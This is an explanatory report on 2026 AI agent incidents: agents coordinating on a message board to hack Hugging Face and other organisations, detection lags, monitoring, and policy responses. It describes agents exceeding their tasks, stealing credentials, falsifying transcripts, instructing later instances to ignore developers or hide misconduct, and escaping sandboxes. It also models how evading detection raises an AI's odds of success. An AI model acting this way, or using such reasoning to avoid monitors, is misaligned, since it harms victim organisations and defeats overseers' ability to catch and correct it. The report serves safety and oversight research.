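Only a quarter of these agents mentioned an assignment or a division of labor. Most seem to have decided independently that the same opportunity was worth pursuing. This is close to what Hubinger expected of copies, which can act together with little persuasion because they tend to reach the same conclusions. The copies of GPT-5.6 Sol joined too, so agents don't have to be the same model to cooperate. Wijk and colleagues say that agents from other companies have also improvised message boards.

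### How well they cooperated

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself to the founder. It had the same impossible task but a much larger budget, so the founder shared all its notes with the newcomer. The newcomer became the board's main organizer. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to the newcomer.

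The agents also developed rules for sharing the board. They posted words such as HOLD and VETO to stop one another from interfering with shared systems. Two of them came up with personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently independently. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. The agents often seemed to understand very terse messages at once, while human conspirators have to spend much more time explaining themselves. The investigators suggest that the agents could do this because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks.

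OpenAI scored each agent separately, so the agents had the kind of conflicting interests that Shah described. Some of the group's experiments tested the effect of this conflict. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it never sees how its work is scored, but it can leave behind a program that sends information about the scoring to the board. Several agents did this to the possible benefit of the others, even though they gained nothing themselves and risked failing their own tasks.

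One agent hesitated because it had a very large budget left. Others urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." It had already seen a flag that the group had worked out improperly and believed that the scorer would fail it for that, so it was sacrificing less than it appears. By contrast, the agent that had first proposed these experiments deleted its own version minutes before submitting. It estimated that the program had less than a 5% chance of helping and perhaps more than a 20% chance of spoiling its task.

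So copies can have separate interests and act on them, but this rarely stopped the group from working together. The investigators noticed no agents trying to free-ride on the others' work. One of the researchers they consulted said that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could partly explain this. If so, the agents may have cooperated less because they were copies than because they had been rewarded for it, and models trained differently might be worse at it.

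The agents still made many mistakes. One announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did. Another discovered that someone had overwritten its work despite its request to hold off. Several appear to have crashed their own runs in experiments, and others wasted effort confidently predicting system resets that didn't happen when expected.

By July 13, the group had not found a general way to fool the scorer it imagined. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have alone. But they find it hard to say how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

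The nonexistent scorer may be the best example of what a group of copies does badly. Adding more agents gave the board more labor but few independent opinions about whether the scorer was real. Agents that reason alike can agree on a plan quickly but may also miss its flaws. A takeover attempt by such a group might therefore stay secret and then fail completely because every member misunderstood the same safeguard.

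### The agents that did not join

About 500 of the agents on the board did not attack Hugging Face, but not all of them refused. By the afternoon of July 11, the vast majority of the agents then using the board were taking part. Most of the others had probably finished, run out of budget or not yet found the board. Before the attack, most of the board's activity was about other ways to cheat, such as swapping the target software for an easier version or altering transcripts.

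Wijk and colleagues describe only one agent that refused outright, because it recognized the activity as malicious. A second continued to use stolen credentials but would not delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it thought doing so posed serious ethical risks.

In another case, an agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, from an account it had no right to use. It asked the board for consent. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first agent dropped it. The agent that objected was itself probably hacking Hugging Face, so it didn't object to all misconduct. But the veto worked, which suggests that agents in a group like this can talk each other out of some plans.

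The investigators searched all the transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or hacking. They found between three and six that considered it, and none that tried. Some of these agents thought it was not their job, and some saw no easy way to reach anyone. Others treated the message board as a suitable authority and took their concerns there.

Many agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and a few worried about the ethics. One explained its decision to carry on: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its choice depended partly on what the others were doing, which would make the agents' choices correlated even if they had been different models. The same tendency might have stopped the attack if the first few agents to hear about it had objected loudly.

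This silence is not conclusive evidence that AI agents don't inform on one another. If each of the 1,200 agents had the same independent chance of trying to warn a human, we can be 95% confident that this chance was below about 0.25%, since none did. But even at 0.25%, a plot by 700 such agents would have only a 17% chance of staying secret. And because the agents influenced one another, they provide less evidence than 1,200 independent cases would.

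The agents also had no obvious person to tell. A developer could repeat the situation in a test, give the agents a clear way to report problems, and count how many use it. If reports became common, that would suggest the agents stayed silent in July more because they lacked a clear way to report than out of loyalty.

### Secrecy and aims beyond the test

In the incident, hundreds of agents found one another, divided up the work and broke into a real company within a few days, although OpenAI had tried to keep them apart. This demonstrated ability should make people much less confident that misaligned AIs would fail because they can't organize.

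It is much weaker evidence that agents can keep secrets from people. The agents left their messages where OpenAI could read them and discussed their plans openly in their reasoning. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. In the clearest cases, one agent gave a harmless-sounding description to a malicious change it was submitting to Hugging Face, and another considered keeping a method off the board, partly because wide use might lead someone to fix the weakness it relied on.

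The agents put far more effort into deceiving the scorer. At least 20% showed a clear interest in tampering with the transcripts of their actions, and about 7% managed to falsify some entries. The falsified entries the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot, but the investigators note that subtler ones would have been harder to find. The agents wanted a better score. But human investigators rely on the same transcripts, so an agent that wanted to deceive people could use the same skill.

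Similarity between AIs is a problem for investigators as well. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One copy described an agent's malicious submission to Hugging Face without making clear that the submission was deceptive. Another copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have *overstated* the problem, partly because the other agents on the board had approved the submission. The investigators did not catch Sol lying, but they are not confident they would have. Using another developer's model might reduce this risk, unless Hubinger is right that different developers' models will tend to be alike.

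The incident also provides little evidence about whether agents would stay committed to a shared aim for months. Each agent had been given a test that would end within days. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes their actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, but the agents were still trying to get a passing score, so they had nothing to wait for after the test ended.

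Some of the agents' work outlasted them. The founder passed its notes to a successor, and agents near the end of their runs collected information that they would never see. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice of signing messages. Future agents with an aim that matters beyond a single test could pass it on in the same way, so no single agent would have to survive. Whether these agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances remains unknown, because OpenAI and the investigators had agreed not to examine that question. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

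## How soon misbehaving agents have been caught

The agents that attacked Hugging Face discussed their plans openly in records that OpenAI kept, but OpenAI did not connect the agents to the attack until nine days after it began. Even a clumsy attempt by an AI is a useful warning only if somebody finds the evidence before a later attempt succeeds.

Suppose a misaligned AI keeps making attempts at some goal. Each attempt succeeds with probability a. With probability d it fails and people discover it, and they stop the AI. Otherwise it fails without anyone noticing, and the AI tries again. If S is the chance that the AI succeeds before people discover it, then

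S = a + (1 − a − d) × S, which gives S = a / (a + d).

If a is 2% and d is 10%, the AI succeeds first about 17% of the time. The 88% of attempts that fail unnoticed give no warning and don't affect this figure. They only delay the outcome, by about seven attempts on average.

An AI's chance of succeeding before it is discovered depends only on the ratio of a, its chance of success per attempt, to d, its chance of discovery per attempt. An AI with plenty of time should therefore prefer a plan that is hard to detect over one that is more likely to succeed on each attempt. Suppose a plan has a 0.5% chance of success and a 0.5% chance of discovery per attempt. An AI that keeps trying it has a 50% chance of succeeding before it is discovered, and on average it will fail unnoticed 99 times before either happens.

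The formula assumes that people discover a failure as soon as it happens. In 2026 they usually took much longer.

### Acts, discoveries and disclosures

News reports tend to give the date a company disclosed an incident, which may be months after the company found out. Three other dates matter: when the AI acted, when someone able to respond discovered the act, and when someone worked out whose AI was responsible. The *detection lag* is the time from the act to its discovery.

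| Incident in 2026 | Act | Discovery | Attribution | Disclosure | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 13 | July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
| Break-in at Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | By August 12 | By August 12 | Agency told September 10, public September 24 | OpenAI, in a review |
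| Three break-ins by Claude models | From April | July 24 | July 24 | July 30 | Anthropic, in a review |
| OpenAI model uses an exposed key without permission | May 15 | May 25 | May 25 | September 16 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI model tells its next instance to ignore developers' messages | July 18 | August 9 | August 9 | September 16 | OpenAI |

Hugging Face noticed the attack while it was still going on. It ended the attack two days later with help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. But Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it.

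OpenAI had already missed three warning signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board around May 26, along with cases of forbidden internet access. On June 27, a monitoring tool detected a port sweep, a scan for ways into other computers. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after the software store crashed, responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it. They blocked the weaknesses they knew of before the tests resumed. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not recognize the significance of the message board at the time.

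The alarms worked, and people investigated them. The investigators treated what they found as a software fault, and the agents got around the fix within days.

On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about a different intrusion, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems, finally led OpenAI to discover that its agents were also behind the Hugging Face attack. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on July 20 to cancel some credentials it had found among the agents' files, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's software store in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack anyway.

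The agents took less than 13 hours to go from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator access on several of its clusters. OpenAI's first alert came eight days after the attack began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Agents that wanted to stay hidden could try to use such credentials to stop the tool from detecting them.

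### A break-in that the victim missed

The agent that broke into the Medicare portal had the innocent task of researching public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by August 12, about 55 days after it happened, during a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, 29 days later.

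The email went to an inbox for tips from the public. *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They read the message about 36 hours after it arrived. On September 15 they confirmed the weakness, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office heard about it four days later.

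Services Australia had not noticed the break-in on its own. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would also look at why government systems had failed to detect it.

OpenAI's account of the damage also changed. Its email said that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), OpenAI's public statement at the end of September said that the model had retrieved some credentials, but still said that it had accessed no individual patient records. A government deciding how seriously to take a first report should expect corrections.

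### Break-ins found by looking for them

Anthropic found its incidents because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began reviewing old test runs on July 23, stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so it had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic contacted the victims on July 27, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything.

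In one of the attacks, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public registry of Python software, whose security systems automatically removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. One was a security company's malware scanner, and the model used credentials stolen from it to reach more of that company's systems. PyPI treated the package as ordinary malware, and the public learned that an AI had written it only after Anthropic's review.

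OpenAI found some of its smaller incidents sooner. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes six of them, and Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* gives lags of 10 days for the model that used an exposed key and 22 days for the one that wrote instructions to its next instance. A third incident probably went unnoticed for about seven months. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* dates one unauthorized upload to October 2025, and this seems to be the upload of data about lakes that OpenAI discovered on May 25, 2026, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*.

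Other developers have also been slow to report. Around September 19, Google confirmed a May incident involving its Gemini model. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to the Indian Express, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI reported their incidents months after they happened.

An earlier case, at Meta in March, had more immediate effects. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* describes an agent that answered a technical question on an internal forum without permission. An employee followed its bad advice, which exposed sensitive data to unauthorized engineers for more than two hours. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data. A company has a good chance of quickly noticing a mistake that disrupts its own systems, but an agent's break-in at another organization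 may cause the agent's developer no trouble.

A victim that catches an agent during an attack may still not learn where it came from. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reports that in December the AI search company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent looking for credentials to its cloud services, and that related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. Before anyone could count this as misalignment, they would have to establish whether the agent had chosen to steal or was following a criminal's instructions.

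### What a delay is worth to an AI

The detection lag can be added to the race. Suppose the AI makes one attempt a day, and people discover a failed attempt only k days later. The AI carries on in the meantime, so it gets k extra attempts. Its chance of succeeding before anyone stops it is then

S = a / (a + d) + d / (a + d) × [1 − (1 − a)ᵏ].

With a at 2% and d at 10%, as before, lags like those of 2026 make a large difference.

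| Detection lag | Similar to | Chance that the AI succeeds first |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17% |
| 8 days | OpenAI's first alert after the Hugging Face attack began | 29% |
| 55 days | The Medicare break-in | 73% |
| 90 days | The earliest of Anthropic's incidents | 86% |

As far as anyone can tell, the agents of 2026 had no lasting aim, so they would not have used the time like this. But an AI whose copies share a lasting aim could use all of it and might make far more than one attempt a day.

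Under these assumptions, finding failures faster can help more than finding a larger share of them. With a 55-day lag, doubling d from 10% to 20% lowers the AI's chance of success only from 73% to 70%. Cutting the lag to 8 days while leaving d at 10% lowers it to 29%.

### Counting only the cases that somebody caught

The table includes only incidents that somebody found. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI's warning that its reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models". The companies also chose most of what was investigated. Even the independent investigation of the Hugging Face attack covered only July 7 to July 13, because that was the period OpenAI asked about, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the alarms of May and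 June and the July 19 attacks on OpenAI's own systems.

The same bias makes detection lags look shorter than they are. Suppose people find half of all incidents after one month and the other half after two years. The true average lag is 12.5 months. But if the first incidents happened only a year ago, every known case will have a lag of one month.

The discoveries aren't independent either. The attack on Hugging Face prompted both Anthropic's review and the OpenAI review that found the Medicare break-in. One obvious failure led people to several less obvious ones, which lends some support to the view that an early failure would expose the rest. Without that attack, some of the less obvious failures might still be unknown.

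Calculating a rate requires counting all the runs, including those in which nothing went wrong. AISI did this for the hacking exercise in which it compared seven models. It found 19 unsanctioned actions between July 25 and 28, spread across 10 of 122 runs (8%). With so few runs, the true rate could easily be 5% or 14%. Anthropic's three incidents involved 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. The rates differ so much partly because AISI counted unsanctioned actions in a single exercise, while Anthropic counted break-ins at real organizations across many kinds of tests.

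A search that finds nothing is also informative if the searcher reports it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), citing the Guardian, says that Anthropic told Australian legislators in October that it had found no unauthorized contact with their government's systems in its transcripts. The strength of this evidence depends on how good the search was. Anthropic reported three break-ins in July, and the total had risen to four by September.

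Developers could estimate how many incidents they miss by having two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents. If it has also found half of all the incidents, there are 30 in total, and the two teams together have found 25 and missed 5. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way. The estimate will be too low if some incidents are hard for both teams to find, as a careful AI's would be.

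### Deciding in advance what counts as a sign

Some researchers want people to agree on the warning signs before they see them. Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for threats, and proposes seven indicators:

- scheming, or pursuing unwanted goals while appearing aligned
- manipulation of vulnerable users or human operators
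- deception
- self-preserving behavior, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorized acquisition of resources
- competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation
- gradual loss of good behavior while a system is in use.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, says that all seven indicators have already appeared in experiments or in real use. It ranks the seriousness of the evidence from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, nobody has observed any indicator. At level 1, indicators appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in deployed systems, and level 3 covers consistent patterns across several of them. Signs of level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer correct the system.

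The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It started in a controlled test, which fits level 1, but it did measurable harm to a real company and involved deception and acquiring resources without authorization, which look more like level 4. The scale is based on the assumption that the effects of a test stay within it, but in 2026 they often spread outside.

A patient AI would be even harder to place on the scale, which measures what people have observed. If the AI hid perfectly, the scale would stay at level 0 until it acted. The Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually. If it is right, the indicators should give people time to respond, but people can't use the indicators to find out whether it is right.

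### Reading what the models write to themselves

Much of what people know about these agents' motives comes from the models' written reasoning. A developer can have another model check this reasoning for signs of misbehavior. The Hugging Face agents wrote openly about deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI says none of their observed attempts to falsify transcripts changed the logs its graders and monitors see.

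OpenAI later reviewed the reasoning recorded during training and found that cheating had increased during the training runs behind the attack. In one of the runs, attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems had also increased. In some cases the training had rewarded this behavior. OpenAI had this evidence in its records before the attack but recognized its importance only afterward.

In September 2026, OpenAI said that monitoring GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning had become less dependable. Apparent improvements in newer models are therefore harder to interpret. During long tasks, models write summaries so they can pick up where they left off. Mediafax reports that OpenAI found instructions to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% of those from Astra's training. If both models wrote such instructions equally often,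 OpenAI's monitoring would have to be about eight times worse at catching them in Astra. A decline that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the difference.

OpenAI says it is monitoring reasoning more extensively, adding security alerts and making incident response more centralized. It has also turned off live internet access during training and, in its expanded monitoring, treats unauthorized file sharing by cooperating agents as a top-priority incident. Anthropic says it will monitor test transcripts continuously, improve its tools for investigating them and check its outside testing partners more rigorously.

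Both companies already had stronger safeguards but had left them off to measure the models' full abilities, so some of the models most capable of hacking ran under some of the weakest supervision. OpenAI offers customers a system in which a second model reviews risky actions before the first can take them. When OpenAI tried it on records of the Hugging Face attack, the system flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run tested. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. Both companies made these assessments themselves, after they knew what to look for.

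Under OpenAI's disclosure framework, any employee can flag an incident. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within 6 business days and cases that need a minor investigation within 12, but has set no fixed time for complex ones. Tom's Hardware notes that this last group includes cases affecting outsiders, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice about them as soon as possible. The lack of a deadline may be why the six reports of September 16 left out the Medicare break-in, which OpenAI had recorded more than a month earlier.

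A developer could measure how likely it is to discover an attempt, and how quickly, by planting fake misbehavior among real records and tracking how much of it people report and when. The exercise would have to include the people who receive the alerts, because in June OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert and the test continued anyway.

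## How companies and governments have responded

In June, OpenAI's staff looked into an alarm and then carried on. Governments and voters can do the same, so a failure that people find and understand may still change nothing.

At least eight conditions must hold for an event to bring about real limits on dangerous AI. The table roughly grades the attack on Hugging Face against each one.

| Condition | What it requires | Hugging Face attack |
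|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event actually happens | Met |
| Timely | It comes while people can still prevent something worse | Unclear |
| Visceral | People feel it, and don't just read about it | Weak |
| Sudden | It happens fast enough to seem like a single moment | Partly met |
| Unexpected | It surprises the people whose minds have to change | Partly met |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI caused it | Met |
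| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Partly met |
| Ready policy | Someone has already prepared a workable response | Weak |

If each of the eight conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all of them would hold only 17% of the time. The conditions aren't really independent, and an event can do some good without meeting every one, but the prediction that people will take the risk seriously once something bad happens is still less certain than it sounds.

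Nobody knows yet whether the attack came early enough for the government to respond. It ended on July 13, 2026, almost six months before the Congress elected in November first meets in January 2027. Christiano estimates a one in three chance that an AI able to overthrow the government will exist by November 2027, which would give that Congress about ten months to respond.

The attack killed nobody, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. It lasted less than three days, but the public learned about it in pieces over several weeks. By the end of September, people had also heard about several other break-ins, and each new case was a little less shocking.

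People learn little from an event they already expected. Suppose a skeptic thinks there is a 10% chance that AI could escape human control. If it could, she thinks an attack like this one is 90% likely. If it couldn't, she still thinks the attack is 60% likely, because badly secured software goes wrong all the time. The attack should then raise her estimate that AI could escape control from 10% to only 14%. If she had instead thought the attack only 10% likely if AI could not escape control, her estimate should rise to 50%. Someone who is unmoved by the attack may therefore be reasoning well from different expectations.

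Few people doubt that AI carried out the attack, since OpenAI itself said so. But they can still blame a badly secured test and conclude that companies need better security but don't need to change how fast they build more capable models.

### What shocks have changed before

Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity responds badly to shocks, and their main example is COVID-19. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they recall that biosecurity experts had worried for years about lab leaks, especially from gain-of-function research, which tries to make viruses deadlier or more virulent. Then a pandemic killed millions of people. Researchers still argue about whether it started with a leak, but Yudkowsky and Soares think even a remote chance should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments. Few scientists do these experiments, which have brought little benefit.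 In August 2025 the research was continuing with few restrictions around the world, although the US government seemed inclined to stop funding it.

COVID-19 was visceral and fairly sudden, but nobody could establish its cause. It is therefore a better precedent for harm by an AI that hides its role than for the attack on Hugging Face, where the cause is known.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States toppled the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares take a little hope from this, since politicians who already want to ban superintelligence could use a minor AI disaster in the same way. But a crisis helps whoever has a plan ready, and after an AI disaster that might be a defense ministry with plans for more military AI.

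Aviation is the best example of people learning from failure. Every crash leads to a long, detailed investigation, and Yudkowsky and Soares credit the Federal Aviation Administration with keeping fatal accidents below one per twenty million flight hours. After a crash, the rest of the industry can still apply the lesson. AI developers understand their systems less well than aircraft engineers understand theirs, and they can learn only from failures that leave humans alive and still in control.

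Governments might act on AI without a disaster first. *Warning shots a theory* argues that politicians could wait for a disaster before acting on other dangers because their own lives were not clearly at stake, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Once they realize this, they should treat AI as seriously as a possible war. The essay's best comparison is with nuclear weapons, whose power governments understood before anyone had detonated one. After the Second World War, both the United States and the Soviet Union at least claimed to want complete disarmament.

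But they could not agree on the details, and the first thing governments did when they grasped the bomb's power was try to build one. Politicians who come to believe in superintelligence might also decide to try to get it first. A reader of the essay objected for a different reason, arguing that most people's beliefs about such things are emotional and change only when something visceral happens. The reader thought a vivid fictional scenario might be enough.

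### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI, the company responsible for the attack, reacted quickly. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research systems, it shut down the service that ran its training environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. In August it announced that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling", which included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

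Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* adds that OpenAI also had early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's risk framework. OpenAI might therefore have slowed down somewhat even if its agents had never attacked Hugging Face.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It also canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026). Canceling a release means giving up revenue, so it is better evidence of alarm than any public statement.

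OpenAI resumed training on October 1 after an 11-day pause, with internet access barred. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. OpenAI's wider review has evidently found many more cases than the few that are publicly known in detail.

The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, and OpenAI says that the summer one "did not halt all research". Even if they had stopped all progress at the company, with time horizons doubling about every four months, its models' horizons would now be only around 13% shorter than without the pauses. That would be a very small slowdown, but the pauses may have given the company useful time to repair defenses.

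OpenAI has promised to slow or stop again whenever it finds that continuing would pose an unacceptable safety risk. But OpenAI itself decides which risks are unacceptable, and it also decided when each earlier pause could end.

### Danger or reassurance

Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet, and found ways to communicate across barriers meant to keep them apart. OpenAI says it repaired these weaknesses. It was somewhat reassured because it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors.

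The day before OpenAI's announcement, METR and Redwood Research reported that they had found several other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that the two groups had not verified the fixes.

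People can honestly disagree about whether a narrow escape is a sign of danger or safety. Suppose a company has two safeguards, and an agent does serious harm only if it gets past both. Either both safeguards are strong and each fails 1% of the time, or both are weak and each fails 30% of the time. At first the two possibilities seem equally likely. Then an agent gets past the first safeguard, and the second stops it.

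An engineer who records what each safeguard did should now be about 95% sure that the safeguards are weak, because this result has a 21% chance with weak safeguards and only a 1% chance with strong ones. An executive who records only that no harm occurred should lower his estimate that they are weak from 50% to about 48%, because no harm occurs 99.99% of the time with strong safeguards and 91% of the time with weak ones. Both estimates are correct given what each person recorded, so a company that wants to learn from narrow escapes has to report which safeguards failed, not only that it contained the incident.

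### What the public wants

In a late September poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Pointer reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said "too fast".

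There is much less evidence that the incidents changed people's minds. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20. In that poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question was first asked in March. If the August poll was about the same size, chance could easily produce a difference of almost four points. The August poll also came after news of the Hugging Face attack, so this comparison would miss any jump in July.

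In the same poll, 55% thought that slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while 73% said safe development mattered more than staying ahead of other countries. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think the country must develop AI faster than China, and that very few want to stop it completely. People can hold all these views at once, and politicians can cite these polls to support almost any policy short of a ban.

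AI then became an important issue in the November elections. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). However, people dislike data centers for their noise and their use of power and water, which would be problems even if every model were perfectly obedient. A Minnesota truck driver who spoke about the AP-NORC poll mentioned the film *Terminator*, but his main concern was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

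Such a backlash could still slow AI development by making it harder to build the computers it needs, but it is less likely to produce rules about how closely companies must watch their agents.

### What Washington has done

The first policy ready for use was voluntary. In June, before the attack, President Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine the most advanced models before release. On September 29, he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarizes. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have internal teams check that the monitoring works, and bring in independent outsiders. Trump called the approach "self-policing".

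The White House has since said that the companies are to set up the internal teams and hire outside auditors by the end of 2026, and that an independent committee that will judge whether they keep to the accord is to meet by January 31, 2027. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), which reports these dates, adds that Trump doesn't share the fear of losing control of AI and insists that nobody can slow its development. His main reason is competition with China, although he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, have agreed that AI needs safety measures.

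In October, Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report. Its charter covers whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. It reportedly also covers the possible effects of too much regulation.

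Clayton has taken a firmer tone than the accord. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), he says that a company whose product hacks a website is responsible for the hack. His example was a newly reported case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. Mandatory reporting would be the most direct remedy for the months of silence that followed several of the incidents, but the task force is so far only considering it.

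Congress had little time to act before the elections, and in mid-September *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance as essentially gone. On September 15, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, senators from opposite parties, were pressing their leaders for a vote on an AI bill.

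A week later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the strictest proposal, a pair of bills to ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The House version, described in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), would bar anyone from training, modifying or fine-tuning a system built with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until the department is fully staffed and has safety rules in place. Until then, companies also could not deploy unreleased systems of that scale. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Both bills went to committee.

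Democrats then won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting a bill, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. But according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), in early December lawmakers still had no clear consensus on which core ideas could pass and had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state ones.

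The president could also veto any bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. With 56 senators and at least 259 representatives, Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Some Republicans have joined in proposals to slow AI development, so this is possible, but a bill that could attract so many of them would probably be much weaker than a ban.

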